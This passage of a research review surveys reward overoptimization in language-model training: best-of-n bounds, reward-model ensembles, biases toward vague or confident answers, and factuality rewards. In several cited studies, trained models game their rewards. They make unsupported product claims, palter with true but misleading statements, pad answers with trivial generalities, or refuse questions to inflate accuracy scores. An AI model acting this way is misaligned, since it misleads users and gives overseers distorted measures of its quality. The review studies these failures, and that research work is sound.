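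This value is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although Gao and colleagues treated it as exact. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also gives it as a bound. The derivation assumes that the ranking is continuous, which is false when a model often repeats the same answer. If a model has only two possible answers and gives each half the time, picking the best of even a million drafts can't move it by more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats. For the eight equally likely texts in the minimum-wage example, the limit is ln 8, or 2.08 nats, but the formula gives 5.91 nats for 1,000 drafts.

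For answers of normal length the difference hardly matters, because any exact wording is very improbable. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely answer. With 16 drafts and a δ of one in a million, this limit is about 0.0005 nats.

However, KL divergence is a poor way to compare different optimization methods, because a model's outputs can change in many ways that have nothing to do with the reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and it also took more KL to overoptimize. A researcher testing whether an agreement-based reward makes answers vaguer than an ordinary one should therefore use the same method for both. Comparing best-of-n under one reward with reinforcement learning under the other would mix the effect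 of the reward with the effect of the method, even at equal KL.

### Later results

Many developers now train without a separate reward model. Methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) adjust the language model itself, making the answers people preferred more probable relative to those they rejected. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using language models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, quality again rose and then fell as KL increased, although the largest model showed little or no decline under one of the three methods. When the models were allowed to move far from their starting point, quality usually peaked after only a quarter of the training data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement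 learning fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d did about equally well.

Rafailov and colleagues also found that smaller models, and models that training had changed only a little, relied more on the length of an answer. They suggest that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features. Stock phrases such as "some people argue" are also simple features, so light training might change how often a model uses them before it has much effect on anything harder to learn, such as accuracy. This is a guess, because the study looked only at length.

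In one of their theoretical examples, one rater prefers answer A to answer B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has rated answer C. Under DPO, a model fits these ratings if it gives A and B equally often, but also if it always gives C. Training on the pooled preferences of people who disagree can therefore produce a model that gives an answer none of them has rated. An agreement-based reward would at least include a prediction of what both raters think of C, though there would be no ratings of C to base it on.

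Recent theory also shows that the risk of drawing many drafts in best-of-n depends on whether the reward model is occasionally very wrong. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a worst case in which the loss of true reward is at least 0.17 × √n × ε, where n is the number of drafts and ε is the reward model's typical error. That is 0.67ε for 16 drafts and 5.3ε for 1,000. The loss grows much more slowly if large errors are rare. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that when the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected loss compared with the best available draft is at most proportional to √(ln n). Going from 16 drafts to 1,000 multiplies √n by about 8 but √(ln n) by only 1.6.

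The closest thing to an update of the original experiment is Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for how the amount of training data affects the result. Aouad and colleagues supply one. They prove that if true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no method can gain more than

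σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons people have made, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The limit on K confirms that gains grow at most with the square root of KL. The limit on M is new. Comparisons carry no information about the quality of answers that nobody compared, so the best that a developer can do is to find the best among the 2M or fewer answers that people did compare. With 10,000 comparisons and a p of 0.01, ln(1 + 2pM) is 5.3, so allowing more than 5.3 nats of KL doesn't raise the limit and increases the risk of overoptimization.

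To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each reached with up to 8,192 drafts. That peak rose in line with √(ln M), with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99 across settings. The pattern persisted when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxies, ln M fitted about as well. Like Gao and colleagues, they used no human raters, and they approximated reinforcement learning mathematically instead of training a language model. Their law describes the height of the peak but not how fast quality falls after it.

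If the law holds for each group separately, dividing the ratings between two groups should do little harm, because going from 300,000 comparisons to 150,000 lowers √(ln M) by only 3%. The problem would be groups with very few ratings, and kinds of answer that a group has hardly ever rated.

### Several reward models instead of one

One defense against a reward model's mistakes is to train several models and combine their scores, in the hope that they make different mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with ensembles of five reward models. In some ensembles, each model had its own pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. In others, the models shared pretraining and differed only in the last stage of training.

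All the reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models with separate pretraining chose different winners from the same 16 drafts more than half the time. These differences made ensembles useful. On the Reddit summaries, answers chosen by a single large reward model beat the original model's 85% of the time on average, according to a still larger reward model. An ensemble with shared pretraining reached 87%, and one with separate pretraining 90%. Under reinforcement learning, which moved the language model much further than best-of-n did, some gold-style scores fell while the training reward rose. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with separately pretrained ensembles.

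But all the reward models in the ensemble failed to penalize certain bad habits. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot for helpfulness, the share of its answers in list form rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries trained for general quality doubled in length, while those trained for factual consistency became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Overoptimization can thus make text longer or shorter, depending on what the reward models have learned to reward. You can't tell which has happened from a falling gold score.

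Afrin and Shihab explain why adding more reward models can't remove such errors. If J models have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the error of their mean score has variance

σ² × [1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J]

With ρ = 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.6σ², and averaging a thousand would reduce it only to about 0.5σ². In one audit, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The models' scores also can't reveal an error they all share. If every model overrates lists by the same amount, the scores are the same as they would be if lists really were that good, so detecting the error requires an outside measure of quality.

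Optimization also exploits the errors that evaluators share. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained a language model on grade-school math problems, with a group of language models judging its solutions. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it declined while the group's reward kept rising, as had also happened with a single evaluator.

Some ensembles use their members' lowest score instead of the mean, so that an answer has to satisfy every member, but this has brought little benefit. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum did worse overall than the alternatives, though the differences were small and cautious rules did slightly better than the mean with smaller reward models on Reddit summaries. Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 candidate solutions to each of 120 math problems. Using the minimum led to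 a correct choice on 13 problems, compared with 12 for the mean.

### Why two groups are not an ensemble

Taking the minimum over an ensemble looks just like taking it over groups of people. For two scores, the algebra is the same:

min(u_L, u_R) = (u_L + u_R)/2 − |u_L − u_R|/2

The minimum of two scores is their mean minus half the gap between them, and half the gap is also their standard deviation. Taking the minimum therefore penalizes disagreement in both cases, but disagreement means something different in each.

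The members of an ensemble all estimate the same thing, so a gap between their scores is a sign of error. With unlimited data and enough capacity, the scores would converge and the minimum would equal the mean. Opposed groups, however, want different things. In the minimum-wage example, the text with claims 1 and 2 gets 78% approval in group L and 51% in group R. That gap would remain however many ratings a developer collected, and the minimum would still penalize the text. Afrin and Shihab's equations assume that every score is one underlying quality plus an offset and an error, so applying them to L and R would mean treating a real disagreement about the minimum wage as measurement error. The poor results for the minimum in ensembles therefore don't show that it's a bad way to combine groups, and the good results for ensembles don't show that an agreement-based reward resists overoptimization.

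A reward that uses the minimum over groups could still give some of the protection that ensembles give. Suppose there are two groups, and each group's reward model badly overrates one answer in six. If their errors are independent, both models will overrate the same answer only once in 36. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. A single reward model for everyone, like the one Bakker and colleagues trained, may misjudge an unusual answer in the same direction for both groups.

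Preferences that the groups share also play a different role. They are what an agreement-based reward is meant to satisfy, whether they are for clear sourcing or for answers that avoid the hard part of the question, whereas the danger with an ensemble is that all its members may share an error.

### A wrong prediction or a wrong target

Suppose a developer optimizes for the approval of L and R, and the model ends up giving only claim 1, the number of workers covered. The reward model may have mispredicted the target. Perhaps people in both groups would have preferred the full answer, but they had rated few drafts that detailed, and the reward model scored it too low. Or the reward model may have correctly predicted that the thin answer would win the most approval in both groups, and the developer chose the wrong target by treating approval as a measure of a good answer.

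Gao and colleagues' experiment bears only on misprediction. They acknowledge that their setup covers the gap between a reward model and the labels it learned from, but not the gap between those labels and what people want. If the gold score were the true approval of the less satisfied group, their curves would not reveal a mischosen target, because the proxy and gold scores would rise together while the claims disappeared. The riddle is a small example of this. The gold model scored the pothole answer 0.55 and the correct answer, "A sponge", only 0.48, so by the experiment's own standard, the search through 30,000 drafts ended with a better answer than the correct one.

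The shorter summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' study may be another example. The researchers present the missing numbers as an error that all the reward models shared. But those models scored whether a summary was consistent with its source, and a summary with fewer numbers has fewer chances to contradict it. The models may have predicted consistency quite well. If so, the problem was that scoring only consistency does not reward including numbers.

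More ratings, larger reward models and ensembles all make predictions of approval more accurate. But if approval is the wrong target, they let a developer optimize further toward thin answers before anything looks wrong. Drawing fewer drafts limits the harm from both inaccurate predictions and a wrong target, though a wrong target can reduce content as soon as selection begins, long before any peak. Choosing among three drafts, which amounts to 0.43 nats of optimization, is probably not enough to push a reasonable reward model past its peak, but it could still cause a small loss of content.

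Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by asking people in both groups to rate the optimized answers. If they approve less than the reward model predicted, the model mispredicted their approval. If they approve as much as predicted, but the answers omit facts that an independent checklist includes, approval was the wrong target. Both problems can occur in the same system. A reward model might correctly predict that neither group will miss the figure for restaurant hours, but overrate an answer so empty that both groups would complain.

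## Controlled experiments: whether ordinary preference rewards favor vagueness or confidence

Reward models overrate vague answers, at least on scientific questions. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) showed this with pairs of answers that differed mainly in specificity. Other researchers have found that raters and reward models penalize expressions of doubt. Training for approval could therefore produce confident but vague answers. However, the rewards in all these experiments pool everyone's ratings, so the experiments don't test how requiring approval from opposed groups would change answers.

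### A test with rewritten answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 questions about research on how computers process language. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to cover more aspects of the subject in less detail. It rewrote this vague version into a precise one of about the same length that went deeper into the most relevant point. The reward models compared the two rewrites. If they had compared the vague version with the original answer, their preferences might have reflected some quirk of the rewriting instead of the vagueness.

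The paper illustrates the difference with two answers about the benefits of exercise. The specific answer begins with the claim that regular exercise "reduces visceral fat, lowering inflammation and diabetes risk", then explains how. In the vague answer, exercise "helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being". The vague sentence makes four claims in 12 words and the specific one makes three in 10, or 33 and 30 claims per 100 words, so claim density alone would not distinguish them.

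Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which answer was better. Bharadwaj and colleagues then tested four open reward models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same preference data. For each model, they calculated the skew, which is the share of pairs in which the model scored the vague answer higher, and the miscalibration rate, which is the share in which its choice differed from the human majority's. On average, the models scored the vague answer higher in about 61% of pairs and differed from the human majority in more than half, which is worse than random guessing.

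Three commercial language models used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also favored vague answers more often than people did. Newer models have replaced all three and may judge differently.

Padding gave a similar result. When GPT-4o made answers longer and tried to change nothing else, the reward models favored the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with only 33.7% for people.

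The human judgments of vagueness are less reliable than those of padding. Crowd workers judged the padded answers, but the vagueness questions required expertise, so the researchers judged those themselves. They presumably knew the experiment's purpose, and experts are more likely than most readers to notice a missing technical detail. The agreement rate the researchers report implies that all three judges agreed on about 57% of the pairs that had a clear majority.

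The rewriting may also have changed both the format and the level of detail. In one pair from the test, which the paper prints in abridged form, the vague answer is a list of labeled topics, while the specific one is continuous prose. In a separate test, the reward models favored more structured answers 89.5% of the time, so part of the apparent preference for vagueness could be a preference for lists.

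Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalize vague statements less because they are harder to prove wrong. But the reward models favored vague answers far more often than the human judges did. In the terms used earlier, this gap is a wrong prediction of approval rather than a wrong target. Across the five features studied (vagueness, length, list formatting, jargon and flattery), the correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison averaged −0.12 for human choices and +0.36 for a reward model's choices.

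More training removed much of the error. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the original training data in which neither answer was vague, had GPT-4o make the losing answer vague, and trained the reward models to prefer the winner. With 1,000 such pairs, the skew toward vagueness fell by 29.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 16.5 to 43.2) and miscalibration fell by 22.7 points (9.4 to 36.0). Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. But the researchers used the same instruction to generate vague answers for both training and testing, so the reward models may partly have learned to recognize how GPT-4o follows that instruction. For padding, the same method reduced miscalibration by only 3.4 points, well within the margin of error.

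### Penalties for expressing doubt

Hedging, by contrast, lowered scores in an experiment by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024). *Relying on the Unreliable* tested an open reward model on questions about national capitals, paired with replies that used common phrases. Replies with plain phrases such as "It's" averaged 4.03. Those with emphatic phrases such as "I'm 100% certain" averaged 0.82, and those with doubtful phrases such as "I'm not sure, maybe" averaged −1.86.

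The people whose ratings had trained this reward model were much less hostile to doubt. In the datasets that Zhou and colleagues examined, expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. In direct comparisons, raters chose doubtful text 9% less often than plain text. A reward model normally converts a difference between two scores into a probability that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring text. For the average plain and doubtful replies, that gives

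P(plain preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(4.03 + 1.86)) = 0.997

This reward model therefore predicted that raters would almost always choose the plain reply. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the raters saw whole texts that differed in many ways, while the reward model's test isolated a single phrase. Still, it suggests that raters' mild dislike of doubt can become a severe penalty in a reward model.

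Some of that dislike may be reasonable. Zhou and colleagues also gave nine language models multiple-choice questions and asked them to express their confidence. Answers that expressed doubt were correct 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers that expressed certainty. If the rated texts followed the same pattern, people who marked down hedged answers were often marking down wrong ones.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on identical answers with different confidence scores, so differences in content could not explain their preferences. One copy of each answer ended with a random score from 7 to 10, and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favored the copy with the higher score, even when people had rejected the answer. Language models also reported higher confidence on a multiple-choice test after preference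 training than before it.

To correct the bias, Leng and colleagues trained a reward model further. Let c be an answer that people chose and r one that they rejected. If R is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns a score difference into a probability, the new training minimizes the average of

−log σ(R(c, high) − R(c, low)) − log σ(R(r, low) − R(r, high))

The method trains the reward model to score chosen answers higher when they state high confidence, and rejected answers higher when they state low confidence. On grade-school math problems, it reduced a Llama language model's average gap between stated confidence and accuracy by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points.

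This correction could do harm on subjects that divide people, because the labels record which answers people chose, not which were true. If a developer based the labels on cross-group approval, the reward model would learn to favor confidence in claims that both groups like and doubt about claims that either group dislikes. In the minimum-wage example, it would reward stating firmly how many workers the raise covered and hedging the claim that earnings rose, even though the evidence for the two claims was equally good.

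### Vague and confident at the same time

A reward can favor vague content and confident wording together, because how much a sentence specifies is separate from how firmly it commits the speaker. Here are four ways to report one finding from the minimum-wage example:

| | Plain | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | Low-paid workers' earnings rose by 9%. | Low-paid workers' earnings may have risen by 9%. |
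| Vague | The raise affected low-paid workers' earnings. | The raise may have affected low-paid workers' earnings. |

A reward model with both biases would give its highest score to "The raise affected low-paid workers' earnings." This sentence contains no hedge, and almost any change in earnings would make it true. Readers would probably also take it as confident. In a trivia game run by Zhou and colleagues, 25 participants saw only the opening words of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on the AI about 90% of the time when the opening was plain or emphatic, and about 10% of the time when it expressed doubt.

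None of these studies tested all four combinations of hedged or plain and specific or vague sentences, so it's unclear which bias would be stronger. A hedged but specific sentence might score higher or lower than a plain but vague one.

The results on doubt also make it plausible that raters would penalize hedging by more than 1.5 points per claim, the threshold above which plain assertion scores higher than hedging in the earlier arithmetic. But leaving out the disputed findings still scored higher than asserting or hedging them, as long as raters didn't mind the omission. A reward that discouraged hedging could therefore produce answers with fewer facts and no sign of uncertainty. A researcher who counted words such as "may" and "some argue" would record that as an improvement.

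### Claims before and after training

Reward-model scores show what training encourages, but the language model may change in other ways as well. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, compared models before and after training that rewarded user satisfaction. They used 1,200 simulated shopping scenarios in which an AI assistant helped a shopper who wanted a product with a particular feature. Each scenario had three versions. The assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or left the matter open. Another language model then classified what the assistant claimed. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, a small open model:

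| Information available to the assistant | Claimed the feature, before | Claimed the feature, after | Expressed uncertainty, before | Expressed uncertainty, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 26.3% | 6.3% |

Across the three versions, the share of answers that expressed uncertainty fell from 32.5% to 5.7%. The model became much more definite, mostly by making claims that its information didn't support. Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model "believed" from the probabilities it gave to the options in a multiple-choice question. Training seems to have weakened the link between those estimates and the model's claims more than it damaged the estimates themselves.

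This experiment suggests that training for approval doesn't always push models toward safe, empty answers. But every shopper wanted the same good news, so a definite "yes" was the most pleasing answer whether or not it was true. On the minimum wage, by contrast, no definite claim about earnings or hours pleases both groups.

Liang and colleagues also looked for several kinds of misleading language and found that preference training made paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, more frequent and more harmful. Their example is an investment adviser that confidently mentions a fund's strong past returns and leaves out its high risks. With political prompts, the most common problem was weasel words, phrases such as "many experts say" that avoid making a claim that can be checked. That finding is more relevant to the concern about divisive subjects, but it comes from five finished models,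 including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose developers may have trained them to stay neutral on politics for other reasons.

The labels are also uncertain. When Liang and colleagues asked people to identify these kinds of language, their agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI judge matched the human majority in 70% to 90% of cases, but a majority is weaker evidence of the correct label when people agree so little. Anyone measuring vagueness in political answers is likely to have the same problem.

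### Flatter summaries and neutral choices

Preference training may also remove emotion. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Sentiment variance, a measure of how widely the summaries' emotional tone varied, was 0.210 before reinforcement learning. Afterwards it had fallen by 12%, 42% or 65% (to 0.184, 0.121 or 0.073), depending on the strength of the KL penalty. The paper's own summary gives the loss as 30% to 40%.

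Krasitskii and colleagues attribute the pressure against emotional words mainly to the KL penalty, not the reward, and report that the penalty accounts for about 82% of it. But in their table, 82% is the share of the penalty's own effect on such words that was negative. The corresponding share for the reward model was 58%. These percentages don't show which had the larger effect.

The strongest KL penalty should have kept the variance closest to its original 0.210, but it changed it the most. The paper doesn't explain this, so its account of the cause deserves little weight.

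A flatter summary may also keep every fact, for example if it only drops the words "deeply concerning". In this study, a standard measure of content overlap rose slightly after training, from 35.8 to between 36.2 and 37.1. This fits the prediction of bland style better than the prediction of lost content.

Tests of how finished models handle hard choices give mixed results. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) reports on research led by Penn State in which chatbots chose between transplant patients and showed little of the indecision people show. But in the healthcare decisions in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), five models often avoided choosing. They picked a third option in 79.3% of trials when it was labeled "decide randomly" and in 59.1% when it was labeled "decline to choose".

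The answer format also affects how decisive a model looks. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models on questions about their preferences and allowed them to answer "equal preference" or "depends". The share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models. Forcing a choice would have made the same models look decisive.

Models can also avoid making a choice when they answer in free text. *D2VBench* (2026) examined 100 answers to everyday dilemmas that didn't match any of the available courses of action. In 62 of them, the model passed the problem to an institution such as the police or the courts. The other 38 offered moral generalities with few usable steps. Because the sample included only answers that didn't match an option, it can't show how often models respond in these ways overall.

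None of these tests compared a model before and after preference training, so they can't separate the effect of the reward from the effects of a developer's rules or the wording of the options. They also suggest that a test of agreement-based rewards should let models write freely, because a fixed set of options can hide evasion or encourage it.

### Adding a second group

An agreement-based reward should suppress some biases of ordinary rewards. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, the language-model judges favored answers that flattered the user about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Agreeing with a user's politics would please one group and irritate the other, so requiring approval from both should discourage it.

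Vagueness is different because a vague answer may not irritate either group. Taking the minimum of a reward model's predictions for the two groups doesn't help if the model overrates vague answers for both. Suppose an answer mentions earnings and hours without reporting what happened to them, and 58% of each group would approve of it. The full answer would get 66% from L and 60% from R. If the reward model predicts those two figures correctly but overrates the vague answer by 3 points in both groups, the vague answer is chosen because its predicted minimum is 61%, against 60% for the full answer. The real minimum approval would fall from 60% to 58%.

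The results on confidence are harder to apply. Capital cities and phone features don't divide people politically, so the tests show only that ordinary rewards favor confidence when raters have no side to defend. Pooling the ratings of a divisive claim could hide opposite reactions. If 60% of the raters were in L, for instance, the two groups' reactions to the finding on earnings would cancel out, and the claim would appear to make no difference.

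This evidence suggests that answers will most likely state firmly whatever both groups accept and become vague about the rest, with few hedges anywhere. But that depends on how people react to vagueness when the missing details are politically unwelcome. The judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment had no obvious reason to want less detail about language research. Someone in R who dislikes the finding on earnings might prefer the vague version, and a reward model that predicted this preference would be predicting it correctly.

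## Controlled experiments: rewards for accuracy that led models to claim less

In some experiments, models claimed less after being optimized for accuracy rather than approval. The researchers wanted to stop models from making things up in long answers, and several found that a model can do this by leaving things out. These results only partly apply to rewards based on agreement, because a claim can be certain and still anger half its readers.

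### Scoring a long answer

To score the accuracy of a long answer, a program splits it into atomic claims, each containing one piece of information. It then looks for evidence on each claim and judges whether the evidence supports it. If the evidence supports S of an answer's T claims, the answer's precision is S/T. Several of the studies below use VeriScore, a tool that checks claims against web search results.

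Precision is the share of an answer's claims that are correct, so an answer with one correct claim and no errors scores as high as one with fifty. *Core* (2024) points out that a model asked for a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reproduced five training methods and compared them on the same questions. The method with the highest precision on biographies averaged only 0.4 supported claims per answer, because training on short quiz answers had taught the model to write about three words.

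Adding a claim raises an answer's expected precision, the share of its claims that are correct, only if the claim's probability of being correct is higher than the answer's current precision. If nine of an answer's ten claims are correct, adding one that is 85% likely to be true would lower its expected precision. A model that maximized precision alone would therefore make only the claims it was surest of, and a single claim would be enough.

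Researchers often add a measure of recall, min(1, S/K), where S is the number of correct claims in the answer and K is the number they expect from a good one. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is high only if both are. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses a reward that gives one point for each correct claim and subtracts a fixed penalty ε for every claim. Adding a claim therefore raises the expected reward whenever q, the probability that the claim is correct, exceeds ε, regardless of the answer's length.

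### Terms for detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with a reward that had three parts:

S/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer, otherwise 0)

The first term is approximately precision, the second rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep answers relevant. The judge was a language model that compared each answer with one from the original model. The team tested the results on six sets of questions: LongFact, FAVA, AlpacaFact, Biography, and the hardest parts of Factory and FactBench. They counted supported claims per answer and had GPT-4o judge how often the new answers beat the original model's. These are the averages over the six sets:

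| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

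In the paper's table, with precision as the only reward, the total number of claims fell from 45.6 to 40.1, but the number of supported claims rose. The paper's introduction reports that optimizing for factuality alone taught the model to give much shorter and less detailed answers, but the table doesn't show this.

The likely reason is the 1 that the team added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. With it, one correct claim earns 0.50, ten earn 0.91 and fifty earn 0.98, so the reward favors longer answers as long as the extra claims are reliable. Plain precision, without the added 1, would not reward the extra length.

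The model lost detail more clearly at an earlier stage of the same project, before reinforcement learning. The team drew 10 answers to each training question and trained the model on the most precise one. Supported claims fell by about a quarter, from 23.5 to 17.5. Keeping the best of 10 amounts to at most 1.4 nats of optimization, less than Bakker and colleagues applied with their 16 drafts. But some of the drop may have come from the prompt for those 10 answers, which also asked the model to reason at length before answering.

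When the team rewarded precision and detail but not relevance, both measures improved, but the answers had the lowest win rate with the judge. One early version of the model, when asked who Leon Wildes is, replied that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

The detail term's direct effect depends on its weight. For an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, under the first term alone, another claim raises the expected reward if its chance of being correct is above 73%. A detail weight of 0.01 lowers that threshold only to 72%, while a weight of 0.1 lowers it to 65%. General statements such as those about immigration law are almost certain to be correct, so adding one raises the expected reward in all three cases.

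Amatya and colleagues repeated this training for about a tenth of its original length. Precision on biographies rose slightly, from 35.8% to 36.9%, and supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9 per answer. The reward hardly increased, so we can't tell from this run what full training would do. But about two fifths of the biographies contained true claims that didn't address the question, and the reward was higher for answers with more such claims.

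In another test, they retrained a 2-billion-parameter model with a different method. Its answers went from 7.7 to 10.0 claims per 100 words, but its accuracy, measured by F1 score, fell because unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones.

### Rewarding coverage of expected facts

A reward can also specify which facts an answer should contain. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an untrained model answer each question eight times and extracted the claims from its answers. They then made a checklist for each question from the claims that Wikipedia supported, leaving out duplicates and unimportant claims.

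Part of their reward was the share of the checklist that an answer stated correctly. Another part penalized contradicting the checklist. A third, the truthfulness reward, was the average score that a separate model gave to the answer's claims for how likely they were to be true. This is how a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did on two sets of questions under different combinations:

| Factual reward | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact precision | LongFact recall | LongFact win rate |
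|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.5% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 61.4% | – |
| Truthfulness only | 72.4% | 36.9% | 79.3% | 63.3% | 36.8% |
| Checklist only | 42.4% | 67.8% | 67.2% | 72.9% | 95.0% |
| Both | 55.2% | 68.1% | 70.4% | 77.6% | 94.6% |

Training that rewarded truthfulness alone cut recall by almost half on LongWiki but left it about the same on LongFact. So the loss depends on the questions as well as the reward, perhaps because the model's confidence in its facts was lower on LongWiki, where its precision was much lower before training. Every version of the training also penalized excessive length, which may have contributed to the loss.

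Adding the checklist brought recall back above its starting point on both sets, though precision was lower than with truthfulness alone. A cruder correction, rewarding the number of claims, also raised recall. In a separate comparison, the team trained a related model with a precision reward, and it reached 47.2% recall and 64.7% precision on LongWiki. With the reward for the number of claims added, recall was 61.6% and precision was 56.8%.

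### All or nothing

The strictest reward gives a point only if every claim in the answer is correct. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being correct, an answer with five claims earns the point 77% of the time, and one with twenty claims only 36% of the time. Errors tend to cluster, because a model that has confused two people will get several facts wrong at once. Long answers therefore probably do somewhat better than these figures, but they are still riskier than short ones.

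Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used such a reward, and their models claimed less. They anticipated this problem and subtracted up to 0.2 for answers with little information, plus 0.2 for formatting errors. The penalty for thin answers is too small in the example, where a five-claim answer that incurs all of it still has an expected reward of 0.77 − 0.2 = 0.57, compared with 0.36 for a rich answer with twenty claims. They also trained without a KL penalty.

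On LongFact, training cut the average number of claims in the Qwen3-4B model's answers from 22.6 to 11.2 and raised the share that were correct from 89.9% to 96.2%. That works out to 20.3 correct claims per answer before training and 10.8 after, so nine or ten of the roughly eleven claims dropped per answer were correct. This is the clearest case in these studies of a reward removing correct claims along with false ones. When the reward also covered a summary of the model's reasoning, the loss was smaller, about six correct claims per answer.

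Some of the decline on other questions came from refusals, which Wang and colleagues counted as fully accurate because they contain no claims. Their trained Qwen models refused about 30% of a set of biography questions. They also tried two ways of restoring detail. One rewarded answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's, but it had little effect because the judge preferred the shorter, more accurate ones. The other rewarded the number of claims relative to the original answer, which made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy of the methods compared.

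Refusals can also inflate a model's reported accuracy. One of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a mistake. An answer with probability p of being right earns 3p − 1 points on average, so declining scores higher whenever p is below two thirds. In a test with 500 quiz questions, the model released by that method's developers declined 93%, compared with 10% before training. Its reported accuracy, which excludes refusals, rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

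However, an all-or-nothing reward doesn't always remove true claims. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with one in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. The number of claims in the model's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all the claims it dropped were wrong.

Several differences could explain the two studies' conflicting results. Fewer than a third of the claims in those biographies were initially correct, compared with about nine in ten on LongFact, so the model had many more errors to remove from the biographies. The reward that preserved detail penalized only claims that the evidence contradicted, so true claims that no document mentioned went unpenalized. That study also used a KL penalty. In one test with a weak penalty, the model learned to give brief, uninformative answers. Tripling the coefficient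 prevented this, perhaps only by keeping the model closer to its starting point.

In the same study, an ordinary precision reward, based on the share of claims that were supported, led the model to write broad, trivially true statements, judging by the few sample answers the researchers examined. Its win rate on a general test of answer quality fell from 54.7% to 42.2%, compared with 53.9% after training with the all-or-nothing reward. Partial credit may have let the model raise its score by padding answers with safe generalities.

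These losses aren't inevitable. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of reward using F1, a score that penalizes missing detail. The scores of two small Qwen models changed by less than a point on average, while a Llama model gained more than six points. Training models to abstain hurt scores far more, lowering the smaller Qwen model's from 60.6 to 37.9. Teaching a model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and to write its answer from the reliable steps, worked better. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) similarly trains a model to drop its least certain details first and keep the rest.

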